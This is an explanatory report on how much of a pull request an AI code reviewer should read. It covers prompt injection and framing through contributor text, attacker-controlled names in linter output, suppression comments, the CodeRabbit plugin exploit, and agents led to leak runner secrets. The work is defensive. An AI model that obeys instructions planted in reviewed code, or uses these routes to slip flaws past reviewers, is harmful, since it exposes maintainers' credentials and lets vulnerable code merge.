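# How much of a code change should an AI reviewer see? Tool output, metadata or the full diff

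## What does an AI reviewer read in a pull request, and who wrote it?

In code review, a second person checks a change to a program before it takes effect. On platforms such as GitHub, a contributor submits a proposed set of code changes as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the repository, which holds the project's files and their history. Contributors with access to the repository usually prepare the change on a branch, a parallel line of work inside it. Outsiders prepare it on a fork, their own copy of the repository, and send the pull request from there.

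According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page for a pull request contains a conversation (the description, comments and reviews), the commits, the results of automated checks, and the changed files. A commit is one saved step of the work, with a short message from its author. The changed files appear as a diff, which shows the added and removed lines with a few unchanged lines around them. Alerts from code scanners have their own tab, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*.

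The automated checks are older than language models and work differently. A linter compares code with a fixed set of rules and reports each breach, such as an unused variable. A scanner looks for patterns that tend to be dangerous, or for passwords left in the code. Tests run the program and check whether it does what it should. A project usually runs all of these in a workflow, the scripted steps that a platform such as GitHub Actions carries out when someone opens a pull request. The steps run on a machine called the runner, which usually exists only for that job. Microsoft, whose security researchers have studied attacks on such workflows, notes that a runner can hold access tokens, cloud credentials and keys to outside services along with the code.

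An AI reviewer adds a language model to this machinery. Software gathers material about the pull request, puts it into a prompt with instructions about what to look for, and posts the model's answer as review comments. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes two common arrangements. Maintainers can run a general-purpose coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code in their own workflow, with a prompt they write themselves, or they can install a specialised product such as CodeRabbit, whose inner workings they cannot see. An agent here is a model that can call tools, for example to open files, search the project's history or look something up on the web.

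AI reviewers are now routine. More than 12,000 organisations have GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot, examine every pull request automatically, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Teams usually adopt AI review because programmers with AI tools produce code faster than their colleagues can read it. It is less clear whether AI review relieves that pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up with pull requests. Teams with the worst backlogs may also be the first to switch a reviewer on, so the result doesn't show that the tools are useless. In November 2026 Anthropic launched a set of reviewing agents in beta, as Smith reported in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review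 Bottleneck* (2026). Copilot's most thorough setting now runs eight agents and combines their findings, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*.

### Who controls each input

AI reviewers differ in how much of a pull request the model sees, and most designs fit one of four tiers. In the tool-output tier, the model reads only the findings of linters, scanners or tests. In the metadata tier, it reads facts about the change, such as file names and line counts, but no code. In the diff tier, it reads the changed lines. In the repository tier, it can also read unchanged files, usually as an agent that opens them itself.

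The table below lists what a reviewer may receive, the tier at which each item normally first appears, and who decides what it contains.

| Item | Tier | Who decides what it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the reviewer's operator | All | The vendor and the maintainers |
| Linter and scanner findings | Tool output | The tool, which copies names and paths out of the code |
| Test results and logs | Tool output | The test software, plus anything the contributor's code prints |
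| Line counts and file types | Metadata | Git, the program that tracks changes, computes them from the contributor's change |
| Contributor history | Metadata | The platform records it |
| File paths | Metadata | The contributor, for any file they add or rename |
| Title, description, commit messages | Metadata, if the design includes them | The contributor |
| Comments and replies | Metadata, if the design includes them | The contributor, the maintainers and, on most public projects, anyone with an account |
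| Branch name, account name, email address | Metadata, if the design includes them | The contributor |
| Added lines, with their code comments | Diff | The contributor |
| Removed lines and unchanged lines nearby | Diff | Earlier contributors whose work the maintainers accepted |
| Unchanged files | Repository | Earlier contributors whose work the maintainers accepted |
| Instruction files kept in the repository | Repository | The maintainers or the contributor, depending on which copy the software takes |
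| Linked issues, other repositories, web pages | Repository | Third parties |

The word "metadata" covers two different things. Structural metadata consists of file paths, line counts, file types and contributor history, which the platform or git collects. Author's text consists of the title, description, commit messages and replies that the contributor writes about the change. A description can hold several pages of prose, which a line count cannot. File paths fall in between, because git reports them accurately but the person who created the file chose the name. GitHub's *Script injections* gives a longer list of fields that maintainers should treat as untrusted, including titles, message bodies, labels, branch names and email addresses. GitHub is concerned that a careless workflow might execute such a field as a command. A reviewer's software is likely to paste the same fields into a prompt.

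Tool findings also have mixed authorship. A linter generates the message, but the message includes names the contributor chose, so the tool-output tier still contains some outside text.

A wrong guess about authorship matters most for instruction files, which many projects use to tell the AI reviewer what to look for. According to *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for its hosted reviewer, the text of a file named REVIEW.md goes into every reviewing agent's prompt and takes precedence over the default guidance. Since July 2026, a contributor who edits Copilot's instruction files also changes the instructions for the review of their own pull request, which a maintainer might not expect. Until then, Copilot took these files from the base branch, the version that the maintainers had already accepted. GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026) announced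 that Copilot would take them from the head branch, which holds the contributor's version, so that teams could test new instructions before merging them.

The reviewer may also read text by people who have nothing to do with the pull request. Since November 2026, Copilot has been able to read related public repositories, including their documentation and custom instructions, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). It can also consult outside services that the maintainers have connected. GitHub says in its user guide that this is more likely when the pull request description mentions an item held in one of those services, such as an incident report number. The contributor therefore has some influence over which third-party text the model sees.

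Products differ in these details, sometimes in ways a maintainer would not expect. According to Microsoft, the Claude Code action can read the comments on a pull request. Copilot does not receive replies to its own comments, although people can see them. Microsoft's researchers also found public cases in which someone had placed text where the model receives it but a browser does not display it, so a human reviewer may not see it.

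### Injection, framing and the harm they do

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions contained in the material it is given to process. In code review, that material is the pull request, so the only project access an attacker needs is the ability to open one.

The weakness comes from how language models take in text. A well-built database program keeps commands separate from data, so nothing in the data can become a command. A language model receives the operator's instructions and the contributor's words as one continuous input. Developers can train a model to give priority to the operator, or mark the part of the input that is only data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes these measures as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself lacks. The centre suggests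 thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into using its authority on their behalf. If that is right, better models will follow injected instructions less often, but a designer shouldn't count on the rate reaching zero.

Framing is wording that sways the model's judgment of the code without giving it an instruction. Alexopoulos and colleagues take the term from research on human judgment, where it refers to people letting the presentation of information override its content. They treat the diff as the content of a pull request, and the title, description and commit messages as its presentation. The contributor's description doesn't change whether the code has a vulnerability, so a sound reviewer would reach the same finding under any description.

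Framing is harder to filter out than injection. A filter can search for text that addresses the model or gives it instructions, because an ordinary pull request has little reason to contain such text. But it is normal for a pull request to say that a change is safe, and an honest contributor who has misunderstood their own change may write the same sentence as an attacker.

The damage takes two forms, which call for different defences. In the first, an agent that can run commands, read the runner's credentials or write to the repository may do so for the attacker's benefit. Microsoft's researchers showed that text of the kind that arrives in a pull request could lead the agent in the Claude Code action to read a secret key on the runner and disclose it. Anthropic closed that route in May 2026. In the second, the model reports no problem in vulnerable code, and the project merges it.

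Removing the model's tools and credentials prevents most of the misuse, but it doesn't protect the verdict, because a model that can only write text can still write a misleading review. Prompt injection can lead to either harm, while framing mainly threatens the verdict.

The harm a wrong verdict can do depends on how the project uses it. By default, Copilot's comments do not count towards the approvals a project requires, although a project can configure it to approve changes. Anthropic's hosted reviewer neither approves nor blocks a change, but its documentation explains how a team can use the severity counts from a review in its own workflow to decide what may merge. Where the model only comments, a wrong verdict does harm when a person relies on it. Reviewers now face so much code that this is a realistic way for a vulnerability to get through.

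### Clouatre's three tiers

A developer named Clouatre has published a scheme with three tiers of input for an AI reviewer, which correspond to tool output, metadata and the diff. Clouatre (2025), in *docs*, added the first version to a small tool that installs Goose, an AI agent, on GitHub's runners. A later version keeps the three tiers but revises some of the labels. Each tier has a stated level of injection risk and a human gate, where a person must approve before the pipeline runs or acts.

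| Clouatre's tier | What enters the prompt | Stated injection risk | Human gate | Recommended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool findings in a structured format | None | A person reviews the model's report | Public and open-source repositories, and any project with outside contributors |
| 2 | File statistics and metadata | Low | A person approves beforehand | Private repositories and internal teams |
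| 3 | The full diff | Controlled | Optional | Very small, trusted teams |

Clouatre gives an example workflow for each tier. The tier 1 workflow runs ruff, a Python linter, over the project and appends the findings to a one-line request for a summary. It saves the model's summary to a file that a person can download and posts nothing on the pull request. Clouatre describes the tier 2 input as file paths, change statistics and commit metadata, but the example sends only the names and number of the changed files. The tier 3 workflow sends the whole diff. Clouatre advises teams to start at tier 1 and move up only if they agree that the extra context is worth the extra risk, and thinks most teams never need to move up.

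The scheme is useful because it makes the input a deliberate decision, whereas many teams install a reviewer and accept whatever it reads. Clouatre writes that tier 1 "eliminates" the risk of prompt injection, but also concedes that file paths and error messages in the tool findings can contain text chosen by an attacker. The concession is accurate and contradicts the first claim, so the risk label "none" is better read as "much less than with a diff".

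"Controlled" is a stranger label. Clouatre rated tier 3 as high risk in the 2025 version, and the tier's input has not changed since. Clouatre justifies the milder label by saying that human approval keeps the risk in check, yet the scheme makes approval optional at this tier. clouatre-labs' *Setup Goose Action*, the instructions that accompany the tool, still classes the analysis of diffs as an "Unsafe Pattern". A team that adopts tier 3 without requiring human approval should treat it as high risk.

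The timing of the approval at tier 2 is also unclear. In the 2025 version, a person had to approve before the workflow posted the model's output. In the later version, approval comes "beforehand", which could mean before the model runs at all. Only approval before the run can keep a hostile pull request away from the model, though approval before posting can still stop a bad report from reaching anyone.

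Clouatre reports no attack tests to support the ratings, so they are one engineer's judgment. The ratings also cover only the prompt, but the example workflows start an agent inside a copy of the contributor's code, where it may be able to access more than the prompt contains. Clouatre's three tiers include nothing beyond the diff, while current commercial reviewers use more. For example, the agents in Anthropic's hosted service examine each change in the context of the full codebase. This report therefore adds a fourth tier for the repository.

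### An example: one changed line in a file server

To compare the tiers, suppose a project runs a Python file server. Visitors request files by name, and the server should return only files inside `/srv/files`. A pull request changes one line near the top of `server.py`. In the diff, a minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign marks its replacement.

```diff
 import os
 from pathlib import Path

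 PORT = 8080


 def open_file(name):
     path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join("/srv/files", name))
-    if not Path(path).is_relative_to("/srv/files"):
+    if not path.startswith("/srv/files"):
         raise PermissionError(name)
     return open(path, "rb")
```

The old check compares whole folder names, so it accepts only paths inside `/srv/files`. The new check compares characters. The path of a neighbouring folder, `/srv/files-private`, begins with the same ten characters and passes, so the server would now give out private files. The change also leaves behind an unused import of `Path`, which is harmless.

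Suppose also that this is the contributor's first pull request to the project. It is titled "Simplify path check", and the contributor writes in the description that the new check is equivalent to the old one and faster.

| Tier | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Tool output | `server.py`, line 2: `pathlib.Path` imported but unused |
| Metadata | One file changed, `server.py`, with one line added and one removed; a first-time contributor. If the design includes author's text: the title and the description |
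| Diff | The old check and the new check, with three unchanged lines on each side |
| Repository | The diff, the rest of `server.py`, and any other file the agent opens, including a deployment script that creates `/srv/files-private` |

The linter's finding is correct but unrelated to the security hole. In the metadata tier, the only description of the check comes from the contributor who changed it, and that description is false. It is also a clear case of framing, whether the contributor is lying or mistaken.

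The faulty line first appears in the diff tier. The diff omits the unused import, because git by default shows three unchanged lines on each side of a change and the import is further up the file. A higher tier therefore doesn't automatically contain everything in the tiers below it, and a reviewer that reads only the diff would miss the one problem the linter caught. A careful reader can work out from the diff that the new check is too loose in principle, but the information that a folder named `/srv/files-private` exists on the server comes from the deployment script, which the pull request doesn't change.

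## What can a model tell from tool output alone?

In Clouatre's example workflow for the tool-output tier, the runner downloads the project and the linter Ruff checks every Python file in it. Ruff writes its findings in JSON, a text format with named fields. The workflow then sends the findings to the model with a request for a summary. Ruff signals a failure whenever it finds a problem, so the workflow has to ignore that signal to keep the job from stopping before the model runs.

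Because Ruff checks the whole project, its report mixes problems the pull request introduced with older ones, and no field separates the two. A team that wants a summary of the change alone has to run the linter on the code before and after the change and give the model only the new findings.

The table below shows one finding from Ruff's own tests, taken from the expected output for a small notebook with an unused import (dhruvmanila, 2023, *Add cell field to JSON output format*).

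| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `code` | F401 | The rule that the code breaks |
| `message` | `os` imported but unused | The problem in words |
| `filename` | notebook.ipynb | The file |
| `cell` | 1 | The section of the notebook; empty for an ordinary file |
| `location`, `end_location` | Row 2, columns 8 to 10 | The position of the name `os` |
| `fix` | Delete the import; safe | A suggested repair, and whether it could change how the program behaves |
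| `noqa_row` | 2 | The line where a developer would put a comment to silence the warning |
| `url` | A link | The rule's documentation |

The record gives the position of the problem but not the line of code. It still contains fragments of code, because the message quotes the imported name and a fix that rewrites a line includes the new text. Ruff's ordinary output for human readers now shows suggested fixes as a diff, according to Astral, which makes Ruff, so a workflow that sent this output to the model would be sending code.

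Software that prepares the findings also has to handle missing values. Ruff used to give row 1, column 1 for a finding with no position, which a model could easily mistake for a real location. Since version 0.16.0, these fields can be empty instead, according to the release notes, *pypi ruff 0.16.0*.

### What the model adds to the report

Linters can produce far more findings than anyone will read. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish et al., 2026) reports that PMD, a checker for Java, gave 176,293 warnings on the source code of the web server Apache Tomcat. The warnings came from only 197 rules, so grouping them by rule shortens the list to 197 entries. The full list would not fit in a prompt, so a script has to do the first round of grouping before the model can write up the groups.

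Projects often run several tools that give the same problem different names. An unused import is F401 in Ruff, W0611 in Pylint (*unused-import / W0611*) and py/unused-import in CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner (*Unused import*). A model can recognise from the messages that all three mean the same thing, whereas a script can merge them only if someone has listed the matching rule names.

Ordering the findings by severity is harder, because the tool output may contain little information about it. CodeQL assigns each rule a severity and rates an unused import as a "recommendation". Salesforce's *JSON Run Output Schema Reference* describes a report that merges findings from several tools and counts them at five severity levels. Ruff's record has no severity field, so the model has to rely on prior knowledge of each rule.

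Ruff has a ranking of rule categories, still in preview, but it would serve a security reviewer badly. Astral's *The Ruff Linter* lists the categories in order of decreasing severity, and security comes sixth of nine, below style. The low rank may be because the security rules accept many false alarms in order to miss as little as possible. These rules are also off by default in this scheme, so unless the maintainers switch them on, a model that summarises Ruff's report may have no security findings to rank.

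The model can also explain a finding to someone who doesn't know the rule. According to Astral's *unused-import (F401)*, an unused import slows the program slightly, makes the code harder to read and can lead to files that each need the other loaded first. Sometimes the import is deliberate, such as when a file passes a name on to other files. Files named `__init__.py` often do this, and by default Pylint doesn't check them for unused imports. A model that knows this convention can recognize the file name in a finding and point out that the import is probably intentional. Without the code, it can seldom judge a finding any better.

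### What the model misses

In the file-server example, the model receives a single finding, that line 2 of `server.py` imports `Path` and nothing uses it. It can explain this correctly and recommend deleting the line. If the workflow passes on only new findings, the model might also infer that the pull request removed the last use of `Path`, a tool for handling file paths, from a program that serves files. A careful reviewer would investigate that, but the model has no code to inspect, and the finding would be the same if the contributor had replaced the old check with a sound one.

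A model can tell more from tool output when the tools are better. Suppose the project had a test that requests a file from `/srv/files-private` and passes only if the request is refused. The new check would fail this test, and the model could report the security hole without reading the code. But someone would have had to anticipate that mistake to write the test, and the same is true of every linter rule.

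The tool's report can also omit a finding. According to Astral, a developer can silence Ruff with a comment on a line, in a block or at the top of a file. The model then receives no sign of the finding.

### Sorting real warnings from false ones

Many of the findings that reach the model will be false alarms. *Towards Better Static Code Analysis Reports* (Aladics, Ferenc and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that put the share at 35% to 91%. A model that could identify these would save reviewers a lot of work, and several research groups have tried to build one. Their results are only indirect evidence about the tool-output tier, because all the groups showed the model some code along with the warning.

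Whether a warning is safe to follow often depends on the code. Aladics and colleagues describe two Java projects that received warnings identical except for the class name, each advising the developer to shorten a type declaration. In one project the change is a safe cleanup. In the other, the declaration opens an unnamed class, and the shorter form would not compile in many versions of Java.

Aladics and colleagues built STAF, a small classifier, to sort such warnings and trained it only for this task. They used about a million warnings from 102 Java projects and counted a warning as worth acting on if the developers later fixed it. STAF's input is the message, the flagged line and 25 lines of code on either side. They then removed parts of this input to see how much each contributed, and measured the results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a classifier finds most of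 the relevant items and picks out few wrong ones.

STAF scored 0.89 with all its inputs, 0.86 without the tool's message describing the problem, and 0.79 without the surrounding code, so the surrounding code helped more than the message. But every version kept the flagged line, so the experiment doesn't show how well a classifier would do with the message alone.

These scores also come from a favourable test, in which STAF had trained on other warnings from the same projects. On projects outside its training data, its F1 fell to 0.31. GPT-5, which was given some worked examples and a few lines of code, scored no higher than 0.27 on a sample of 100 warnings. Whether a team fixes a warning depends on the team's habits as well as the code, which may partly explain the low scores.

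*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring what a model gains from seeing more information. The study asked ten models whether CodeQL alerts were real vulnerabilities and gave each model two prompts. The minimal prompt contained the rule's name, the message and the code near the locations CodeQL had flagged. The full prompt added notes on the vulnerability type, a checklist for the decision and a data-flow trace, which follows outside input step by step from where it enters the program to where it could do damage.

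On 58 alerts from seven real Java projects, the full prompt raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.621 to 0.955, and nine of the ten models improved. The published rates imply that GPT-5 dismissed 32 of the 35 false alarms and none of the 23 real vulnerabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell from 0.615 to 0.372. With the full prompt, it dismissed only eight false alarms, leaving reviewers to waste time on the rest, but it didn't dismiss any real vulnerabilities.

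The full prompt changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from seeing more of the program. Iranmanesh and colleagues also tested the prompts on a public benchmark of short, artificial programs, where even the minimal prompt contained the whole file. The full prompt helped less there. GPT-5's score rose from 0.758 to 0.811, and three of the ten models got worse. This suggests that seeing more of the program explains a good part of the gain on real projects, although the two sets of alerts also differ in other ways.

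Agrawal and Ahi (2025), in *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius*, report a similar reduction in false alarms on a larger set of findings. They ran the scanner Semgrep on 25 open-source projects, and 225 of its 350 findings were false alarms. They then passed the findings to Llama 3 8B, a small open model they had trained further on known vulnerabilities. The combined system raised 20 false alarms.

Besides Semgrep's warnings, the model in this system received the code in question, the path of the data through the program and information about which functions call which. In one case, Semgrep flagged a database query that contained a user's input. The model dismissed the warning because the program first converted the input to a whole number, which can't carry an injection attack. Semgrep's warning alone would not have revealed the conversion.

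Agrawal and Ahi's system also reported 170 real vulnerabilities, against 125 for Semgrep alone, so it did more than filter. Those 170 are all the vulnerabilities on the researchers' list for these projects. A perfect result is unusual, and the researchers may have compiled the list partly from the system's own findings.

Deshapriya and colleagues obtained less encouraging results. They suspected that models had seen the public test sets during training, so they used 704 warnings they had labelled by hand. The prompt contained the warning message, a description of the rule and the relevant lines of code, sometimes only the flagged line. The best model's F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.96, depending on the set of warnings. About 70% of the warnings in the set with the top score were false, so a program that called every warning false would have scored 0.83 on it.

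The models' accuracy depended heavily on the rule. For one PMD rule about missing comments, they saw only the flagged line, and in one set of 105 warnings, each of the three models judged at least 97 correctly. Another PMD rule limits how far one part of a program may reach into another, and the relevant code can be scattered across a file. The models judged between 21 and 26 of 45 such warnings correctly on Apache Tomcat, which is close to chance.

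Deshapriya and colleagues also tried two ways to improve the models' results on the two rules with the most errors. In one, several copies of a model debated each warning. In the other, they ran the model five times and took the majority answer. Neither method helped in most cases, although both cost four to five times as much. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the debate cut accuracy on the scattered-code rule from 64% to 33%. Simpler classifiers trained on the same warnings sometimes did better than any of the three models.

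The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and a current model would probably do better given the same code. But even a better model couldn't tell whether a warning is correct when the answer depends on code outside the prompt.

None of the four studies gave a model warnings without any code, and Deshapriya and colleagues describe no such experiment in their review of earlier work. They do describe the reverse, in which Apostolidis and colleagues had a model judge functions without seeing the warnings, and kept a warning only if the model considered its function vulnerable. Aladics and colleagues mention an older attempt by Heckman and Williams, who used characteristics such as the code's history and how often it changed to predict which warnings developers would act on. The useful characteristics varied from project to project.

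No direct measurement therefore supports Clouatre's advice that most teams can stay at the tool-output tier, at least for sorting warnings. The partial comparisons suggest that a model would sort them badly, except where the rule is simple or the answer is clear from the file name. If a summary in this tier labels a warning a false alarm, that judgment is mostly based on how often the rule is wrong in general, so someone should read the code before dismissing the warning.

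## Can an attacker reach the model through tool output?

Security is the usual reason for showing a model only tool findings, despite what it then misses. But a contributor can get text into the tool's report in several ways and can also influence which findings appear in it, although Clouatre's scheme rates this tier's injection risk as "none".

### Names and paths inside a finding

Linters build many of their messages from templates and fill the gaps with text from the code. The *Formatters Reference* in the manual for ESLint, a JavaScript linter, uses an example file that defines a function named `addOne` but never calls it. The report contains the message "'addOne' is defined but never used." ESLint's developers wrote all of that message except the function name, which was chosen by whoever wrote the code.

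A function name can't contain spaces, but a model can easily read words joined by underscores, and languages such as JavaScript and Python set no limit on a name's length. File names can contain spaces and punctuation, and reports normally give a path with each finding. An attacker can easily get a name into the report, since a harmless mistake such as an unused function produces a finding that quotes the function's name.

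The JSON format doesn't prevent a model from treating a function name as an instruction, because a model doesn't separate the fields as strictly as an ordinary program does. The linters' documentation can't show how often a current model would follow such an instruction. A short, odd-looking name is probably a poor place to put one, but if people read only the model's summary, they may not notice the name.

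### Reports that include source code

Some reports contain the code itself. In ESLint's JSON report, the `source` field holds the complete text of the file. According to ESLint's *Node.js API Reference*, this field is present whenever the file has a finding, unless the `output` field replaces it with the text after automatic fixes. A report of one missing semicolon can therefore give a whole file, including its comments, to a model that is supposed to see no code. Deleting both fields wouldn't remove all the code, because suggested fixes contain code too. In ESLint's example, the fix for an unnecessary `else` rewrites the entire function.

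The output of Bandit, a security scanner for Python, includes a `code` field with the flagged line and its neighbours. According to Semgrep, two of its output fields appear only after the user signs in: `lines`, the text of the matching lines, and `metavars`, the pieces of code that matched the variable parts of a rule. A workflow that sent no matched lines to the model could start sending them after someone connects it to an account.

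Many scanners can also write their findings in SARIF, a shared format defined in OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0* (2019). SchemaStore's SARIF schema includes a text field for a file's contents. GitHub's *About SARIF output* explains that CodeQL fills this field only if the user asks, but its findings can include code snippets either way.

| Report | Fields that can contain code | Other fields the contributor can influence |
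|---|---|---|
| Ruff, JSON | `fix` | `message`, `filename` |
| ESLint, JSON | `source`, `output`, `fix`, `suggestions` | `message`, `filePath`, `justification` |
| Bandit, JSON | `code` | `filename` |
| Semgrep Community Edition, JSON | `fix` | `path` |
| Semgrep when signed in, JSON | `lines`, `metavars`, `fix` | `path` |
| Semgrep, SARIF | `snippet`, `insertedContent` | `uri` |
| CodeQL, SARIF | `snippet`, `contextRegion`, `contents` | `message`, `uri` |

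A team that chose the tool-output tier to keep code away from the model may therefore be sending it part of the diff without knowing. Ruff's report is among those that include less code, so the scheme's example workflow is safer than it would be with ESLint.

### Test logs

Tests run the contributor's code, and whatever that code prints normally ends up in the log. The contributor can also add tests with their own failure messages. A raw test log is therefore no safer than a diff against injection. It may be less safe, because a program can assemble text while it runs, so a person or filter searching the diff may not find that text.

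The model rarely needs the log. If the file server had the test described earlier, the test's name and the word "failed" would be enough to report the problem. If the test existed before the pull request, this contributor didn't choose its name. The workflow should take the test files from the base branch so that a contributor can't rewrite the test to pass. Even then, the contributor's code runs alongside the test software and might interfere with the result, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

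### Comments that silence the tools

A contributor can also keep findings out of the report by adding a comment, as with Ruff. Bandit's *Configuration* describes a `nosec` comment, and Semgrep accepts `nosem` by default. Developers need a feature like this because scanners raise so many false alarms. But it relies on the commenter wanting the code to be safe, which a project can't assume about a stranger.

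Maintainers can tell the tools to ignore these comments. Semgrep has the option `--disable-nosem`, ESLint has the setting `allowInlineConfig`, and Bandit has `--ignore-nosec`, according to its Arch Linux manual page. However, this brings back every false alarm the maintainers had already dismissed. A workflow could avoid this by comparing the code before and after the change and reporting only the suppressions that the pull request adds.

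Some reports already include part of this information. ESLint lists suppressed findings separately, GitHub says CodeQL marks findings suppressed in the source code, and Bandit's example report includes a `nosec` count. ESLint's list also includes the justification for each suppression, which is free text written by whoever suppressed the finding. Copying that list into the prompt would give an attacker another route to the model, so the workflow should pass on only the number of suppressed findings.

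*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) shows how easily such gaps arise in practice. A harness here is the software around a model that selects code, runs scanners and collects the results. Evron read the source code of 12 open-source harnesses that look for vulnerabilities, including two that Evron helps maintain, and ran some of their steps without the model. The study describes 13 kinds of steps, before or after the model runs, at which a real vulnerability can be lost.

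Suppression comments are one of the 13. Cisco's ai-deep-sast ran Semgrep without the option that makes it ignore these comments, so a comment could hide a finding, and the reports didn't show when this had happened. Another kind of step skips files based on keywords. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review removed a file's whole change from the diff if a marker for machine-generated code appeared anywhere in it, even when a person had written the file. Rivian's ai-sast skipped every path that contained "log", including `login.py`.

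Evron then built one vulnerable file with several features that harnesses treat as reasons to skip a file, and ran the selection steps of six harnesses on it. All six dropped the file before the model would have seen it. Four dropped it because its name had no extension, one because it was in a test folder, and one because of a false "generated" marker. Only Visa's harness recorded the skip in its report. Evron counts a drop as silent if no report or documented output file discloses it, even if a message appears on the console.

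These results show that the gaps exist but not how common they are, because Evron chose the harnesses for illustration and didn't measure how many vulnerabilities they miss in real projects. The test also didn't check whether an agent that can open files would have found the dropped file by itself. Maintainers fixed many of the problems before the study came out.

Most of these harnesses show code to the model, so they belong to higher tiers. But the tool-output tier depends more on such steps, because the model has no other information about the code. A stronger model wouldn't help, since the finding never reaches it. A second scanner might not help much if it skips files for the same reasons. Evron advises users to read a clean report as "no finding was produced", and a model that summarises tool output should use similar wording.

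### Settings and plugins from the branch under review

Linters often look for their settings in the project they are checking. When Bandit scans a whole folder, it reads a `.bandit` file that can exclude paths and switch off individual tests. ESLint also searches for a settings file by default. In a pull request, the linter may use the contributor's versions of these files, so a contributor could switch off the rule that would have caught the problem.

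Settings can also name plugins, which are extra programs that the linter loads and runs. A contributor who supplies both the settings and the plugin can run code on the machine doing the review. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes a case that Kudelski Security, a security firm, reported to CodeRabbit in January 2025. CodeRabbit ran RuboCop, a linter for Ruby, with settings from the branch under review, and those settings could load a plugin from the same branch. Amiet used this to run code on CodeRabbit's production server.

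The server held keys for several AI providers, a database password and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. More than 80,000 accounts and organisations had installed that app, which had permission to change their code. Amiet puts the number of exposed repositories at one million, which is CodeRabbit's own figure for how many it reviews. He notes that this figure probably includes projects on other platforms, which the GitHub key wouldn't give access to, so the true number may be lower.

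CodeRabbit normally runs such tools in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system, but it had left RuboCop outside. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the credentials within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. It found no other tool outside the sandbox and no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

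The attack didn't depend on persuading the model, so hiding the diff from the model would have made no difference. A sandbox protects the credentials in such a case, but the linter's report still can't be trusted, because code that runs inside the linter can remove real findings or write any text into any field.

Maintainers can avoid this by keeping the settings outside the branch under review. Bandit and ESLint both accept a path to a specific settings file. Maintainers also have to install the linter and its plugins from their own package list, because a pull request can change the list in the branch. However, a pull request that makes a legitimate change to the settings still runs under the old ones until someone accepts the change. Copilot's instruction files involve the same choice between the base branch and the contributor's branch.

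### Rebuilding each finding from permitted fields

Text from a tool's report reaches the model because a script copies it into the prompt. A safer script checks a few values from the report against lists that the maintainers control, then writes a new finding from the values that pass, without copying any free text.

| Part of the finding | What the script checks | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
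| Rule | Its code is on the maintainers' list | The code, with a description and severity from the list |
| File | It is one of the files in the scan | A number, such as "file 1" |
| Line | It is a whole number within the file's length | The same number |
| Message, source code, suggested fix, justification | Not used | Nothing |

In the file-server example, the model would receive a report that file 1 has an unused import (rule F401) on line 2. After the model writes its summary, the script can replace "file 1" with `server.py` for human readers. The script should run separately from the tools, where the contributor's code can't change it.

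ESLint's *Custom Formatters* suggests sending the JSON report to a second program when a project needs more complex processing. That program is a natural place for the filter. The guide's sample formatters print file paths, so they would need changes. ESLint's messages often come with a fixed identifier, which the program can use to look up the message template and leave out any names the contributor chose.

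The script has to work from a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden fields is riskier when report formats change. Gooding (2025) reports in *OpenGrep Restores Fingerprinting in JSON and SARIF Outputs* that OpenGrep, an offshoot of Semgrep, restored the `metavars` information that Semgrep had removed from its Community Edition. A team that switched to OpenGrep with a list of forbidden fields written for the Community Edition could have accidentally started sending code to the model.

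A calculation shows how little room the rebuilt finding leaves for an attacker. Suppose the maintainers use 800 rules and the scan covers 50 files of up to 10,000 lines each. The number of possible findings is

800 × 50 × 10,000 = 400,000,000.

One bit is a choice between two options, so the contributor's choice of one finding carries log₂(400,000,000), or about 29 bits, which is less than four characters of raw text. Linux file systems typically allow 255 bytes in a file name. That is 2,040 bits, or about 71 times as much, though the exact figure is slightly lower because a name can't contain a slash or a null character. A name of that length can hold two or three English sentences.

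The number of bits is an imperfect measure of the risk, though. An attacker can cause many findings, and 72 of them carry more information in total than the file name. But a list of rule codes and line numbers doesn't read as an instruction, and a model is unlikely to decode it as one. The protection comes mainly from leaving no field in which the contributor can write a sentence, and counting bits is a useful way to check that no such field remains.

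### What the filter costs

Removing the names also removes some of the model's few clues, since in this tier the message may be most of what it has. Without the names, the model can't identify `__init__.py`, where an unused import is often intentional, or tell that the unused import in the file server was a tool for handling paths.

The script can restore some of this safely. It can label a file as an `__init__.py` file or a test, since those are fixed categories. It can also pass on names that the current contributor didn't choose, such as paths already on the base branch and names from Python's standard library. In the file-server example, `server.py` and `pathlib.Path` both qualify, so the script could restore the whole finding. Choosing from a list of 10,000 such names adds only about 13 bits. An attacker might get a file with a suspicious name accepted in an earlier pull request, but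 a person would have had a chance to see it first.

With strict filtering, the model has less to contribute, because a script alone could print the maintainers' description of each rule. The model can still merge, explain and rank the findings, but a plain table may be enough for a small project with one linter.

The script also needs a way to handle values it doesn't recognise. If it silently drops them, it creates the kind of gap that Evron found. ESLint, for example, gives no rule name when it can't parse a file, so a filter that requires a known rule would discard the only sign that the check failed. The script should instead tell the model that one file was unreadable, and save the original report where people can read it but the model can't. Evron similarly recommends that harnesses record errors as "not analyzed" and list everything they skipped, with the reason.

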